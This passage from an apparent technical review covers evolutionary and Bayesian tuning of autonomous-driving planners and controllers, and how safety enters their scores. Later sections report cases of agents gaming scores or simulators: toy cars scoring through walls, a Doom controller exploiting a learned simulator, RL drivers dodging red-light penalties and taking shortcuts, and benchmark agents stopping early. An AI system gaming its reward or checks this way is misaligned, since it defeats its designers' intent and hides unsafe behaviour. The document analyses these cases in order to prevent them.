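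Vrajitoru concludes that a shorter line does not always give a faster race, but the car's speed was constant, so the fastest run must also have been the shortest drive. The car covers about 93 m in four seconds, so the evolved line on E-Road must have led to a longer drive than the other line, even though it was shorter on the map. Either the map was wrong or the car did not follow the lines closely.

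The map is the more likely cause. Errors in measuring curvature had distorted the reconstructed tracks, and Vrajitoru scaled the curvature down to make their shapes look more like the originals. The search therefore found short lines for a map that did not quite match the real track. Evolving the E-Road line on a map with stronger curvature cut its race time to 148.57 s, which was still slower than the standard curves.

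The comparison of lengths also slightly favoured evolution, because the standard curves kept offsets within ±0.8 so that the whole car stayed on the track, while the evolved offsets could reach ±1, which put the car's centre on the track's edge.

Even on a perfect map, path length is a poor substitute for travel time once speed can vary. An example is a right-angled bend on a road 10 m wide, with an inner edge of radius 20 m and an outer edge of radius 30 m, ignoring the width of the car. The shortest line follows the inner edge. A wider line starts at the outer edge, touches the inner edge halfway round and returns to the outer edge, with a radius of 54 m. Measured between the same two points along the road, the inside line is 80 m long and the wide line 85 m. With a friction coefficient of 0.9, the wide line allows 21.9 m/s throughout and takes 3.9 s. The inside line allows only 13.3 m/s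 in the bend and takes about 4.9 s, even if the car can accelerate as hard as it brakes. A search for the shortest path would therefore choose the inside line, although it is about a second slower.

More control points did not help either. Vrajitoru (2019), in *Trajectory Optimization for Car Races using Genetic Algorithms*, varied their spacing on a track whose centreline measured 649. With one control point for every 30 points on the map, the evolved line measured 722. With one for every five, it measured 3,179, almost five times the length of the centreline. The finer encoding can reproduce nearly every line that the coarser one can, so its best possible line should be at least about as short. With so many numbers to set, the search failed to find that line and returned a zigzag.

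Researchers now also study how to choose the score itself. Bayona, Sierra-García and colleagues did so for automated guided vehicles in factories, where the obstacles do not move and the optimisation can run offline (*In search of the best fitness function for optimum generation of trajectories*, 2024). Racing lines are also still used as a test, and a 2026 study from TU Wien applied CMA-ES to them in work with physical cars.

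### Planning against the clock

An offline search can run overnight, but a genetic solver inside a model predictive controller must return a command within a fraction of a second, whether or not the search has converged.

The planner by Arrigoni and colleagues searches for a fixed number of generations, then uses the best plan it has found. That plan can break a limit, because the planner only penalises violations. This is more likely in an emergency, because the previous plan, which helps to start each search, may no longer be useful.

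In *EVOR*, Nallaperuma, Neumann and colleagues (2014) used a much simpler search to drive a car in TORCS. The search keeps one candidate with two numbers, one for steering and one for acceleration or braking. It repeatedly changes one of the numbers at random and keeps the new version if it scores at least as well. At the simulator's time limit, the car carries out the current candidate. In their experiments, EVOR beat the best existing computer drivers on most tracks.

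EVOR's score rewards distance from the track edges. It also rewards speed, but only if the car could stop before the point where its present course would meet an edge. Nallaperuma and colleagues found this rule safe but inefficient, so they changed the distance it used, increasing long distances and reducing short ones. On an open stretch, the car could then be rewarded for a speed slightly too high for it to stop in time. That may be sensible in a racing game, but it shows that designers can remove a safety margin from the fitness function before the search starts.

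In *Accelerating genetic optimization of nonlinear model predictive control*, Mostafa, Aly and Elliethy (2023) measured how often solvers ran out of time. They ran the controller on a small embedded computer connected to a laptop that simulated the vehicle. They counted a solver as converged if it brought the cost function below a chosen threshold before the control cycle ended.

| Solver, simulated ground vehicle | Cycles converged | Average computing time | Average cost |
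|---|---|---|---|
| Standard genetic algorithm | 30% | 38.9 ms | 5.7 |
| Genetic algorithm seeded from previous plans | 36% | 35.2 ms | 5.9 |
| Mostafa and colleagues' solver | 66% | 19.2 ms | 3.4 |

The solver predicts how far the new plan is likely to differ from the old one and searches only that far around it. When the prediction looks unreliable, the solver searches the full range again. In tests with noise unlike that in its training data, it did about as well as the standard algorithm, so its advantage depends on conditions that resemble the training simulations.

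A solver that fails to converge may still produce a safe plan, because convergence depends on a chosen threshold. In tests on a simulated drone, a looser threshold raised the convergence rate by accepting worse plans. The seeded algorithm also converged more often than the standard one, but its average cost was slightly higher. Still, even the best solver missed its target in a third of cycles, so using the fallback is part of normal driving.

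Mostafa and colleagues discard candidates that break the constraints. If none remain, or if time runs out, their solver reuses the previous plan, moved forward by one step, though their pseudocode does this only if no candidate remains. The old plan satisfied the constraints when the solver made it, but it doesn't account for the latest sensor readings. At 20 m/s, with a 50 ms cycle, a car that reuses a plan three times in a row travels 3 m without taking account of anything new, such as a pedestrian who stepped out during that time.

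### Evolving a network that draws the path

A path evolved for one road can't be used on another, and an onboard planner has to search again in every cycle. A third option is to evolve a neural network that produces a path directly from observations of the surroundings. *NeuroTrajectory* (Grigorescu, Trasnea and colleagues, 2019) does this with a genetic algorithm whose candidates are complete sets of network weights. The network takes a series of occupancy grids, which are overhead maps of free space and obstacles, and returns the car's next five positions.

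NeuroTrajectory scores each candidate network separately on its path to the destination, its sideways motion and its forward speed, whereas Arrigoni's planner adds such terms together with chosen weights. One network dominates another if it is at least as good on all three scores and better on at least one. The networks that no other dominates form the Pareto front, and the search carries some of them into the next generation unchanged. Keeping the scores separate avoids choosing weights before the search, but someone still has to pick one network from the front afterwards and so decide how much comfort to trade for speed.

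During training, the paths became shorter and the speeds higher. Sideways motion also increased. Grigorescu and colleagues interpret its slower rise as a sign that the network was learning to avoid hazardous movements, but the search was supposed to reduce sideways motion. Their vehicle model also assumes that the tyres never slip, so it has no cornering limit to penalise excessive speed.

The study compared the network's paths with those of human drivers over 20 km of simulated driving and 50 km each of motorway and city recordings. The two baselines were the Dynamic Window Approach, a conventional method for avoiding collisions, and End2End, a network trained to imitate driving commands. The table gives the root-mean-square distance from the human path.

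| Test | NeuroTrajectory | Dynamic Window Approach | End2End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | 2.09 m | 2.68 m | 5.97 m |
| Motorway | 0.90 m | 1.74 m | 4.12 m |
| City | 3.73 m | 4.81 m | 15.71 m |

The comparison with the Dynamic Window Approach is more informative than the one with End2End, because End2End could steer only in steps of 3° and its error was calculated using a straight line in the steering direction instead of a predicted path.

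NeuroTrajectory generally outperformed the Dynamic Window Approach, but some of its largest errors were worse. Its largest lengthwise error on the motorway was 2.92 m, compared with 2.04 m for the Dynamic Window Approach. Its largest sideways error in the city was 8.51 m, compared with 6.84 m. A single error of that size can cause a crash, even when the average error is small.

Distance from a human path is also only a substitute for measuring safety, since a path one metre to the left of the human's may be just as safe on an empty road but fatal beside a lorry. The test recordings were separate from the training data, so the results show some ability to handle new drives. But Grigorescu and colleagues left motion control outside the study, and the human kept driving during the road recordings, so the network never had to recover after its own mistake had put the car in a bad position.

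## Simulation studies that tune controller settings

A tracking controller usually keeps the same settings across roads, so settings that suit only the tuning scenarios can cause problems elsewhere. Some tuning studies still use only one track or one recorded drive.

### The settings and the score

Besides PID gains and lookahead distances, a search can tune the rules of a fuzzy controller or the cost weights of an MPC controller. A fuzzy controller follows rules such as "if the car is far to the left, steer firmly to the right", and the search moves the boundaries that define "far" and "firmly". Researchers have tuned such a controller to steer a physical Citroën C3.

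An MPC controller chooses its commands by minimising a cost such as

q · (distance from the path)² + r · (change in steering)²

added up over the next few seconds. If q is large compared with r, the car returns to its path quickly and steers sharply. If q is small, the car drifts back gently. Only the ratio matters, because doubling both weights doubles the cost of every plan and leaves the cheapest plan the same. Engineers can therefore fix one weight and search over the others.

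The search needs a fitness function separate from this cost, such as lap time or tracking error, because it could otherwise improve its score just by shrinking all the weights. It gets this measure from a closed-loop simulation. At each step, the controller reads the simulated car's state and issues a command, and the simulator moves the car, so an early steering error affects everything that follows.

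The usual measure of tracking error is the root-mean-square (RMS) error, the square root of the average squared error. It can hide rare, large errors. A car that is always 10 cm off its path has an RMS error of 10 cm, but so does a car that follows its path perfectly 99% of the time and is a metre off the other 1%.

### Six optimisers on a simulated racing car

Zheng and colleagues compared six gradient-free optimisers on a simulated racing car weighing 3 to 4 kg. Each candidate consisted of the car's mass, its centre of gravity, its lowest and highest speeds, 100 sideways offsets that shaped the racing line, and the controller's settings. The pure pursuit controller has only one setting, so each candidate using it had 105 numbers. The score was the time for two laps of the Spielberg track, and each optimiser was limited to 9,600 simulations. CMA-ES took about 25 minutes to run these on a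 desktop processor.

| Optimiser | How it produces new candidates | Best time for two laps |
|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | Draws from a bell curve that adapts to the best candidates | 66.69 s |
| Particle swarm | Moves each candidate towards its own best position and the group's | 96.39 s |
| Differential evolution, "noisy" version | Adds differences between candidates to an average of the better ones | 99.85 s |
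| Differential evolution, "two-point" version | Adds differences between candidates to the best one | 100.20 s |
| One-plus-one | Makes random changes around a single candidate | 110.21 s |
| Random search | Draws every candidate at random | 115.29 s |

Zheng and colleagues give one best time per optimiser, so the table does not show how much luck contributed. But CMA-ES's best time was almost 30 s faster than the next best, and it stayed between 66.69 and 73.78 s when they varied the population from 6 to 96. They suggest that CMA-ES did well because it can explore beyond the region covered by its first candidates. Its best car had a top speed of 14.99 m/s, just under the search's limit of 15 m/s, while the other optimisers' best cars stayed below 11 m/s.

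The limits on the search mattered as much as the optimiser. When Zheng and colleagues widened the permitted ranges for mass, centre of gravity, speed and lookahead distance but kept the same search budget, CMA-ES found no candidate that could finish two laps.

They also used CMA-ES with two other controllers. The Stanley controller, which takes its name from the car that won the 2005 DARPA Grand Challenge for driverless vehicles, sets the steering angle to

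heading error + arctan(k · e / v)

where e is the distance from the path, v is the speed and k is an adjustable gain. A linear quadratic regulator (LQR) multiplies each deviation from the path by a fixed gain. It calculates those gains from a linear model of the car and a set of cost weights, and the search tunes the weights, of which there were five.

The best two-lap times were 66.69 s with pure pursuit, 92.13 s with Stanley and 62.18 s with LQR. These times aren't a comparison of the controllers alone, because each search also evolved its own racing line, speeds and car. A fairer test used the same racing line for both an untuned and a tuned LQR controller. A conventional method had calculated this line by minimising curvature. The car took 73.64 s with the untuned controller and 69.34 s with the tuned one. Tuning therefore saved 4.3 s, even though the search had tuned the controller on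 a different line round the same track.

The search produced an oddly low Stanley gain of 0.0097. By the formula above, a car half a metre off its path at 1.85 m/s, the lowest speed in its settings, would add only about 0.15° of steering to correct the error, so the controller was steering almost entirely by heading. That can work when every run starts in the same place and the search has shaped the path to suit the controller, but the car would have almost no ability to return to its path after a disturbance.

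Zheng and colleagues ran separate searches for Silverstone (89.56 s) and Monza (113.04 s), but they don't report testing any winning solution on another track. The racing line would be useless there, but they could have tried the controller settings.

Zheng and colleagues tested how sensitive the best pure-pursuit candidate was to small changes by adding random noise to its numbers and running 100 simulations at each noise level. Even at the lowest levels, 30% to 40% of the altered candidates failed to complete two laps. With enough noise in the racing line and speeds, all of them failed. The fastest LQR car drifted round tight corners 2 to 3 m/s faster than a car on a conventional racing line. They conclude that their method exploits the simulated dynamics by finding extremely rare combinations of settings, and that such driving would be unstable on a real car.

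### Tuning MPC weights for a simulated Renault Zoe

In *Autonomous driving using an optimized neural network based adaptive LPV-MPC controller* (2025), Kebbati, Ait-Oufroukh and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to tune the cost weights of an adaptive MPC. Their group had presented nearly the same study in 2022 as *Autonomous driving using GA-optimized neural network based adaptive LPV-MPC controller*. The controller is adaptive because a neural network keeps estimating how strongly the tyres resist sideways slip, and the MPC updates its model of the car to match.

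The search used 20 candidates and 15 generations, or roughly 300 simulations, compared with 9,600 for each of Zheng's optimisers. It chose parents by switching at random between roulette-wheel selection and tournaments. In a tournament, the best of a small random group becomes a parent. Roulette-wheel selection converges faster, while small tournaments select weaker candidates more often and keep the population varied. Uniform crossover then took each number from either parent at random, and mutation added normally distributed changes. The fitness function was the RMS error in speed, heading and sideways position. Kebbati and colleagues do not explain how they combined the three errors into one score.

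They don't name the manoeuvre they used for tuning either. In the test, the car followed a winding path at 5 to 21 m/s in winds of 25 to 50 m/s (90 to 180 km/h). The RMS errors were 0.0217 m in position and 0.101 m/s in speed, the same values they report for the end of the tuning, so the test was probably the tuning run itself. If so, these errors are not evidence of how well the controller would work on other roads.

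Other figures in the study are hard to reconcile. The largest reported speed error is 0.087 m/s, which is smaller than the reported RMS error, although an RMS error can never exceed the largest single error. The model has five state variables, but the tuned result lists six state weights. The friction coefficient is 0.2, typical of an icy road, in the 2022 version and 0.82 in the 2025 version, yet the tuned weights are the same.

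The tuned controller followed the path much more closely than an earlier one, whose RMS position error was 0.1367 m. But the earlier controller also used a simpler model of the car and a separate PID controller for speed, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from the genetic algorithm.

In a follow-up, *RNN-based linear parameter varying adaptive model predictive control for autonomous driving* (2025), the group combined the genetic algorithm with a particle swarm and tested the result on a double lane change and on another winding path in strong wind. Again, they do not name the manoeuvre they used for tuning.

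*Neural Network and ANFIS based auto-adaptive MPC for path tracking* (2025), an earlier study from the same group first presented in 2021, used a much broader tuning set than a single drive. A particle swarm tuned the MPC for speeds from 3 to 27 m/s, friction coefficients from 0.5 to 0.9 and side winds of up to 30 m/s in either direction, producing a small table of settings for different conditions. The tuning set leaves out snow and ice, which have friction coefficients below 0.5.

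### Tuning towards an expert's drive

Engineers can also score a controller by how closely it imitates a good driver. In *Automatic Parameter Tuning of Self-Driving Vehicles*, Wu, Nenchev and Rathgeber (2024) tuned five MPC weights this way at BMW, using one recorded drive on a test track. The driver entered a right-hand bend at about 90 km/h, then slowed to about 60 km/h for a tight left turn. The score added up the squared differences between the simulated and recorded drives.

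Wu and colleagues used three local methods instead of evolutionary search, each improving a hand-tuned starting point step by step. The error fell from 34.9 to 32.0 with a Kalman filter, 29.6 with gradient descent and 28.2 with maximum likelihood estimation. Each method ended with different weights, because the problem has several local optima.

Nearly all of this score came from sideways position. The score added squared metres to squared radians without rescaling them, so heading made up less than 0.1% of the total and curvature even less. As a result, the best-scoring weights matched the driver's curvature about 30% worse than the hand-tuned ones did.

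Wu and colleagues wanted a controller that would behave similarly in other situations, but they report results only for the drive they tuned on. They leave tuning across several scenarios to future work.

### Bayesian optimisation

Bayesian optimisation is the main alternative to evolutionary search when only a few trials are feasible. It fits a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of each untried setting and estimates the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then tries a setting with a good predicted score or a very uncertain prediction. It may need only tens of trials, which makes it practical on a physical car. Zhao, Pfefferkorn and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Learning of Vehicle Controller Parameters via Multi-Fidelity Bayesian Optimization*, reduced the number of real trials further by combining them with simulation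 data.

Bayesian optimisation has the same weakness as evolutionary search if the score rewards only speed. *TurboMPC* (2026) used it to tune MPC weights in simulation, then raced a vehicle with the best ones. The car was significantly faster than with hand-tuned weights, which had made it brake at every turn. The new weights let it depart from its planned controls and drive closer to the limits of its grip.

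In *Performance-driven Constrained Optimal Auto-Tuner for MPC*, Gassol Puigjaner, Prajapat and colleagues (2025) added a condition that every trial must meet, such as a maximum lap time. Suppose the limit is 12 s, a tested setting almost certainly gives a lap of 10 s or less, and changing a weight by one unit can change the lap time by at most 4 s. The program may then try any value within half a unit of the tested one. In simulation and with a 1:28-scale car, trials broke the limit less often with this method than with the others tested.

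That reasoning fails if a tiny change in a weight turns a 10 s lap into a crash. Distance from the edge of the track usually changes more gradually, so it is a better quantity to limit. *Lipschitz Safe Bayesian Optimization for Automotive Control* (Menn, Pelizzari and colleagues, 2025) applied several safety limits at once while tuning a self-driving car's tracking controller. Neither the simulated car nor the test vehicle left the track.

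The studies compare Bayesian methods with one another, with hand tuning or with other kinds of search, so they don't show whether Bayesian or evolutionary search finds better driving settings. A review, *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026), cites a benchmark against metaheuristics, the family that includes evolutionary search, but it concerns control engineering in general. The number of trials a team can run is a reasonable guide to which method to use. CMA-ES suits thousands of quick simulations, and Bayesian optimisation suits a few dozen drives on a test track.

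### Penalties, constraints and Pareto fronts

The simplest way to include safety in the score is a weighted penalty:

score = journey time + w · collision rate

where w is the number of seconds that one collision costs, and lower scores are better. Suppose a new setting saves 3 s but raises the collision rate by 0.2 percentage points. The search rejects it only if w · 0.002 is greater than 3, so w must exceed 1,500 s per collision. A weight of 1,000 s may sound severe, but the search would still accept the more dangerous setting.

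Even the right weight works only if the extra collisions occur in the tuning set. With 100 independent scenarios, there is an 82% chance that none occurs, in which case the new setting scores 3 s better whatever the weight. If one does occur, the measured collision rate rises by one percentage point, and any weight above 300 s is enough to reject the setting.

A penalty also doesn't stop the search from trying dangerous settings. *Bayesian Optimization Parameter Tuning Framework for a Lyapunov Based Path Following Controller* (2025) heavily penalised unstable trials on a physical vehicle. The vehicle still became unstable frequently between the 17th and 24th trials, while the program was exploring settings it had little data on.

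A hard constraint rejects any candidate that collides, however fast it is. This removes the need to choose a weight for collisions, but a candidate that rarely collides can still pass if it happens not to collide during the simulated runs.

In *Risk-Constrained MPPI Tuning with Update-Aware MA-ES Racing*, Kimiaei, Khalili-Amirabadi and Jalaeian-Farimani (2026) tune a controller while limiting its probability of failure. The controller simulates many random command sequences and averages them, giving more weight to the better ones. An evolution strategy related to CMA-ES searches for the controller's settings, and "racing" refers to a statistical contest between candidates. The same settings can succeed in one trial and fail in the next because the starting position, obstacles, sensors and controls all vary at random. The program therefore repeats the trials until the remaining uncertainty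 would barely affect the next generation. The final controller must then pass a separate set of trials to be accepted.

Kimiaei and colleagues' method was competitive with the standard version of the evolution strategy on three simulated vehicle models. They do not claim that it makes physical vehicles safe, and their statistical guarantees apply only to the distribution of scenarios they specify.

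A third option is to treat safety as a separate objective and look for the Pareto front, the settings that no other setting dominates. The numbers in this example are invented.

| Setting | Journey time | Collision rate | On the Pareto front? | Cost per collision at which it has the best weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 s | 0.50% | yes | below 1,500 s |
| B | 63 s | 0.30% | yes | 1,500 to 3,500 s |
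| C | 67 s | 0.25% | yes | none |
| D | 70 s | 0.10% | yes | above 3,500 s |
| E | 71 s | 0.20% | no | none |

D dominates E because it is both faster and safer. C is on the Pareto front, but optimising a weighted score would never select it, because B or D scores better at every weight. A Pareto search shows engineers all four reasonable choices and how much safety they gain for each extra second, but they may still choose A.

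Zheng and colleagues suggested a Pareto search as a remedy for cars tuned only for lap time, but did not try one. *Learning the Pareto Space of Multi-Objective Autonomous Driving* (2026) applied the idea to recorded automated driving, scoring each moment for safety, efficiency and interaction with other road users. Only 43 moments, or 0.23%, were on the Pareto front. A moment on an empty road may score better on all three measures than a moment in dense traffic, however well the car in traffic drives, so the low percentage doesn't mean the cars drove badly the rest of the time. To compare controllers fairly, engineers need to test them in the same scenarios.

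A Pareto-optimal setting is also of little use if the objectives measure the wrong things. In *BlurDriving* (2026), an optimiser adjusted visual blur for people driving in virtual reality. It found a wide range of Pareto-optimal settings, but these did not improve objective driving performance. The participants' subjective ratings, which were among the objectives, tended to agree more with one another than with measured driving safety.

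### When the tuning set contains no relevant collision

In the earlier braking example, every leader in the tuning set brakes at 4 m/s², so any gap above 4 m passes. That includes a 5 m gap, which is far too short if the leader brakes at 8 m/s².

A collision penalty has no effect here because any weight multiplied by zero collisions is zero. The 5 m gap also satisfies a hard constraint on collisions. In a Pareto search, all gaps above 4 m have the same collision rate, so the shortest dominates the others and the front shrinks to a single point. Repeating the trials only reduces the uncertainty around an estimated collision rate of zero. Bayesian optimisation with a collision limit would also classify the gap as safe, because its model is fitted to the same trials.

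Tuning a controller to imitate an expert may work better. A careful driver might keep a 30 m gap even on a day when nobody brakes hard, and a controller tuned to copy that drive would keep a similar gap. However, the recording would not show how to respond to an emergency, and BMW's lane-keeping drive was irrelevant to following distances.

Scoring the smallest distance between the cars, instead of counting collisions, also helps a little. The gap shrinks by 4 m when the leader brakes at 4 m/s², so requiring a clearance of at least 2 m would raise the chosen gap to 6 m. That is still 14 m less than the 20 m needed when the leader brakes at 8 m/s². The search would find the 20 m gap if engineers added a leader that brakes this hard to the tuning set. They could also impose the following distance from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety as a constraint, which works even if the tuning set contains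 no collisions.

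## Recorded cases of evolved drivers exploiting the score or the simulator

A search can also find loopholes that its designers never thought of. Togelius and Lucas recorded several in *Evolving Controllers for Simulated Car Racing* (2005), in which they evolved drivers for a simulated toy car.

### Toy cars that used the walls

The simulator modelled a 17 cm radio-controlled car on a walled track with a box in the middle. The score was the distance the car covered in 500 time steps. To measure it, the program placed five aim points round the track and counted how many the car reached in order, with partial credit for approaching the next one. A score of 5 meant one lap.

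Each search had 100 candidates and normally ran for 100 generations. In every generation, the program replaced the lower-scoring half with copies of the other half, then mutated all but the best two candidates.

One type of neural network received the car's position, speed and direction but no information about the walls. Most searches with it reached a score of about 3, and at least one exceeded 6. The fittest network never drove properly round the track, although a score above 6 looks like more than a lap. It steered into the box in the middle, where the car came close enough to the aim points on the left of the track to earn progress from the other side of the wall.

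Another network received only the elapsed time, with no information about the car's position or the track (open-loop control). In most searches, it learned to accelerate into the walls at the right angle and speed to bounce around just over half the track. It changed its command only once or twice per drive.

The only controllers that raced well had three wall sensors and a sensor for the direction of the next aim point. They drove at close to full speed and hit walls only where the rebound helped. The best of ten scored 16.04, beating the best human score of 15.97, which a conference delegate achieved once on the keyboard. The difference is about 1% of a lap. It is also weak evidence of greater skill, because each search had evaluated 10,000 drives, while the human players had only a few attempts each.

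Whether a rebound counts as an exploit depends on the kind of car the driver is meant to control. Togelius and Lucas built their simulator to reproduce how real toy cars survive hitting walls, so a toy racer could fairly use rebounds. In a full-size car, the same impact would be a crash. The score penalised collisions only through the time they wasted. When Togelius and Lucas removed the wall sensors, the evolved cars hit the same protruding wall once a lap and still averaged 11.76, almost as much as the human players' average best of 11.86.

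### What random starting positions removed

In these searches, the car always started from the same place, facing the same way. Togelius and Lucas also ran searches that varied the start. On a 400 by 300 pixel track, the starting point varied by up to 10 pixels sideways and 30 lengthways, and the direction by up to 30° either way. Each candidate's score in these varied searches was its average over three drives. The table gives the average score of the best drivers from ten searches.

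| Controller | Fixed start | Random starts |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop network | 2.72 | 0.17 |
| Fixed list of 500 commands | 2.23 | 1.36 |
| Network with position, speed and direction | 2.94 | 1.84 |
| Sensor-based network | 13.59 | 12.4 |
| Sensor-based network without the aim-point sensor | 10.97 | 11.33 |

Random starts stopped cars that couldn't sense the walls from exploiting rebounds, because such a car can repeat a series of bounces only if it hits the first wall at the same place and angle every time. With varied starts, the open-loop searches produced cars that mostly drove in circles. The sensor-based drivers lost only 9% of their score because they could respond to where they were. Togelius and Lucas attribute that loss to slower cornering.

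The fitness function still let a car gain progress through the wall of the box, wherever it started. It also still did not penalise collisions themselves, so a driver with sensors could use a rebound whenever one saved time.

The drivers in each column of the table evolved under that column's conditions, so the table doesn't test transfer between conditions. For example, it doesn't show how a driver evolved from the fixed start would perform if it started elsewhere. All the searches used the same track, and Togelius and Lucas note that they would need other tracks to distinguish good driving from behaviour optimised for this one.

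### An evolved player in a learned simulator

Researchers can also add randomness to the simulator itself. Ha and Schmidhuber (2018), in *World Models*, tested this after CMA-ES had exploited a simulator they had trained on recordings. The task was not driving but a scenario from the shooting game Doom, in which the player dodges monsters' fireballs and the score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play, trained neural networks to predict what would happen next, and evolved a controller inside those predictions.

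In some early runs, the controller moved in a way that stopped the monsters from firing. If a fireball began to form, the controller's movements made it vanish. This isn't possible in the real game. The predictions were unreliable in situations unlike the recorded games, and the search found movements that led to those situations. The controller also received the predictor's internal state, which made the predictor easier to manipulate.

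Ha and Schmidhuber then varied the "temperature", a setting that controls how much randomness goes into the predictions.

| Temperature | Score in the learned simulator | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

The controllers with near-perfect scores in the simulator did no better in the real game than random play, which scores 210. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the controller did. This failure resembles tuning on a set of scenarios without collisions more than it resembles a controller finding a clever exploit. Higher temperatures made the simulation more random, so exploits worked less reliably and dodging was more useful, but too much randomness made the game too hard to learn.

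The simulated scores fell steadily as the temperature rose, but the real score peaked at a temperature of 1.15. Ha and Schmidhuber could find that peak only by playing the real game, which for a car would mean test drives. *Dropout's Dream Land* (2021) used CMA-ES to evolve controllers in randomly altered versions of a learned simulator, and the version could change at every time step. It used the real game only for testing.

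World Models also includes a car-racing experiment, separate from the fireball exploit. A controller with 867 parameters averaged 906 points on 100 randomly generated tracks, just above the 900 needed to solve the task. The controller evolved in the racing game itself, and the learned model supplied only its inputs, so the score does not show that driving skills transfer out of a learned simulator.

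### Driving cases from 2025 and 2026

The recent driving cases involve reinforcement learning, which improves a driver by trial and error, using rewards received during the drive, instead of breeding from the best of a population. They are still relevant because both methods can exploit the same flaws. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour. In one, a simulated humanoid slid along on its hips in an experiment on how little its feet could touch the ground. An evolutionary algorithm had earlier solved a similar problem by turning a six-legged robot upside down.

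*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) describes drivers trained by reinforcement learning on a map of Tartu, Estonia, then tested in CARLA, a detailed driving simulator. In training, a car lost reward for crossing a stop line on a red light. The line covered only the lane entering the junction, so some cars drove round it using the oncoming lane.

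Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 red-light violations and attributed about 16% to this trick. The rest occurred because CARLA penalises a car that has crossed the line but not fully entered the junction when the light turns red, whereas the training score did not.

In the same project's early experiments, cars took sharp bends at speeds no real car could manage. Sisask and colleagues then limited each car's grip, with a friction coefficient drawn at random between 0.7 and 1.3, so that a car entering a bend too fast ran wide. This range leaves out most slippery roads, including the wet road with a coefficient of 0.5 in the earlier cornering example.

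Some AI drivers in the racing game Gran Turismo 7 gained an advantage by taking illegal shortcuts. To train them, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, asked a language model to write reward functions, trained a driver on each by reinforcement learning, and based the next round on the best. This repeated selection of reward functions resembled evolutionary search, although the drivers themselves did not evolve.

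Ma and colleagues responded by ranking a driver last if it spent too long off the course or in contact with other cars. They took the limits from the worst results of five training runs of GT Sophy, Sony's champion-level racing program. All ten final drivers stayed within both limits when the system tried several reward functions per round and a person commented on the results. Eight of ten did so with one reward function per round, and three of ten when a language model replaced the person. These counts do not measure how many drivers took shortcuts, because a driver could fail through contact alone or pass despite taking a few brief shortcuts.

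*A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing* (2025), also for Gran Turismo 7, uses a reward function that penalises cutting corners and using barriers to change direction quickly. The barrier penalty grows with the car's speed and contact time, so the toy cars' rebounds would have incurred a large penalty.

Benchmarks can have loopholes too. CARLA's main score multiplies the percentage of the route completed by a factor that shrinks with every infraction. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) points out that a car that commits infractions at a steady rate can lose points by driving further. Suppose each infraction multiplies the score by 0.7 and a car commits one in every tenth of the route. It scores 2.8 if it finishes, but 10.3 if it stops after 30%.

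*Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) reports that agents benefited from stopping early under version 2.0 of CARLA's leaderboard. Version 2.1 changed the penalty to encourage them to finish their routes. An evolutionary search using the old score would have needed a rule against standing still. PlanT 2.0 uses a normalised score on long routes but keeps the official score on two other benchmarks.

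### Sorting the cases by flaw

Dharna and colleagues distinguish flaws in the objective from flaws in the environment. For driving, flaws in the tuning set are a useful third category, since the toy cars' blind rebounds depended on a single starting position.

| Flaw | Case | Search method | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring rule | Toy car collects progress through a wall (2005) | Evolution | None reported |
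| Scoring rule | Cars pass red lights in the oncoming lane (2026) | Reinforcement learning | Extra penalty proposed, not tested |
| Scoring rule | Racing drivers take illegal shortcuts (2025) | Reinforcement learning | Limit on time off the course when judging drivers |
| Simulator | Player makes fireballs vanish (2018) | Evolution (CMA-ES) | More randomness in the predictions |
| Simulator | Racing car drifts with settings that almost any change would spoil (2022) | Evolution (CMA-ES) | Pareto search suggested, not tried |
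| Simulator | Cars corner faster than tyres allow (2026) | Reinforcement learning | Limit on friction |
| Tuning set | Toy car bounces blindly round half the track (2005) | Evolution | Random starts |

The best-known racing exploit took advantage of the scoring rules in CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. A boat trained by reinforcement learning found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It circled there, catching fire and hitting other boats, and scored on average 20% more than human players without finishing the race. The designers had assumed that points would reflect progress through the course.

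*Evolving Neural Controllers for Xpilot-AI Racing Using Neuroevolution of Augmenting Topologies* (2025) describes a fitness function that would not reward this kind of circling. Progress along the track earns most of the score, and a car gets a speed bonus only while it is making progress. The bonus is capped so that speed cannot dominate the score.

Engineers may miss a faulty score even when they test the driver on new tracks or in a physical car, if they grade those tests with the same score. To find the fault, someone has to watch the drives or measure something the score leaves out.

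### Are these just bugs?

One could argue that these are ordinary bugs that engineers can correct, and corrections did help in several cases. Random starts stopped the blind rebounds, and extra randomness raised the score in the real Doom game from about 200 to 1,092.

But closing one loophole may leave others open. Dharna and colleagues describe a simulated game of hide-and-seek in which the hiders picked up a wall and ran away with it indefinitely. The designers added boundaries and a penalty for leaving the play area. As training continued, seekers learned to ride on top of boxes, and hiders pushed ramps out through the walls.

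Agents found similar exploits in a combat benchmark based on the game StarCraft II. They earned rewards for damaging enemies, so they let the enemies' shields regenerate and damaged them again. Dharna and colleagues report that after a patch fixed this, agents learned to leave the area in which the training program controlled them, so that the game's own software took over and fought for them. Both examples used reinforcement learning, and neither involved driving.

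Few of the driving studies included a systematic check for remaining exploits. Togelius and Lucas wrote that the weak spots in their fitness function "must be rectified", but they report no search with a corrected version. Sisask and colleagues watched many recordings, including 117 stop-sign violations, but CARLA had already flagged these drives, so they would not have included an exploit that CARLA's rules also missed. Ma and colleagues ran 100 races per driver and kept only the middle half by performance, which could hide rare bad behaviour.

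Ha and Schmidhuber's test in the real game was a stronger check, because any remaining trick that worked only in the learned simulator would have lowered the real score, even if no one had identified it. The test could not reveal a flaw in the scoring rule, since the game and the simulator both counted survival time.

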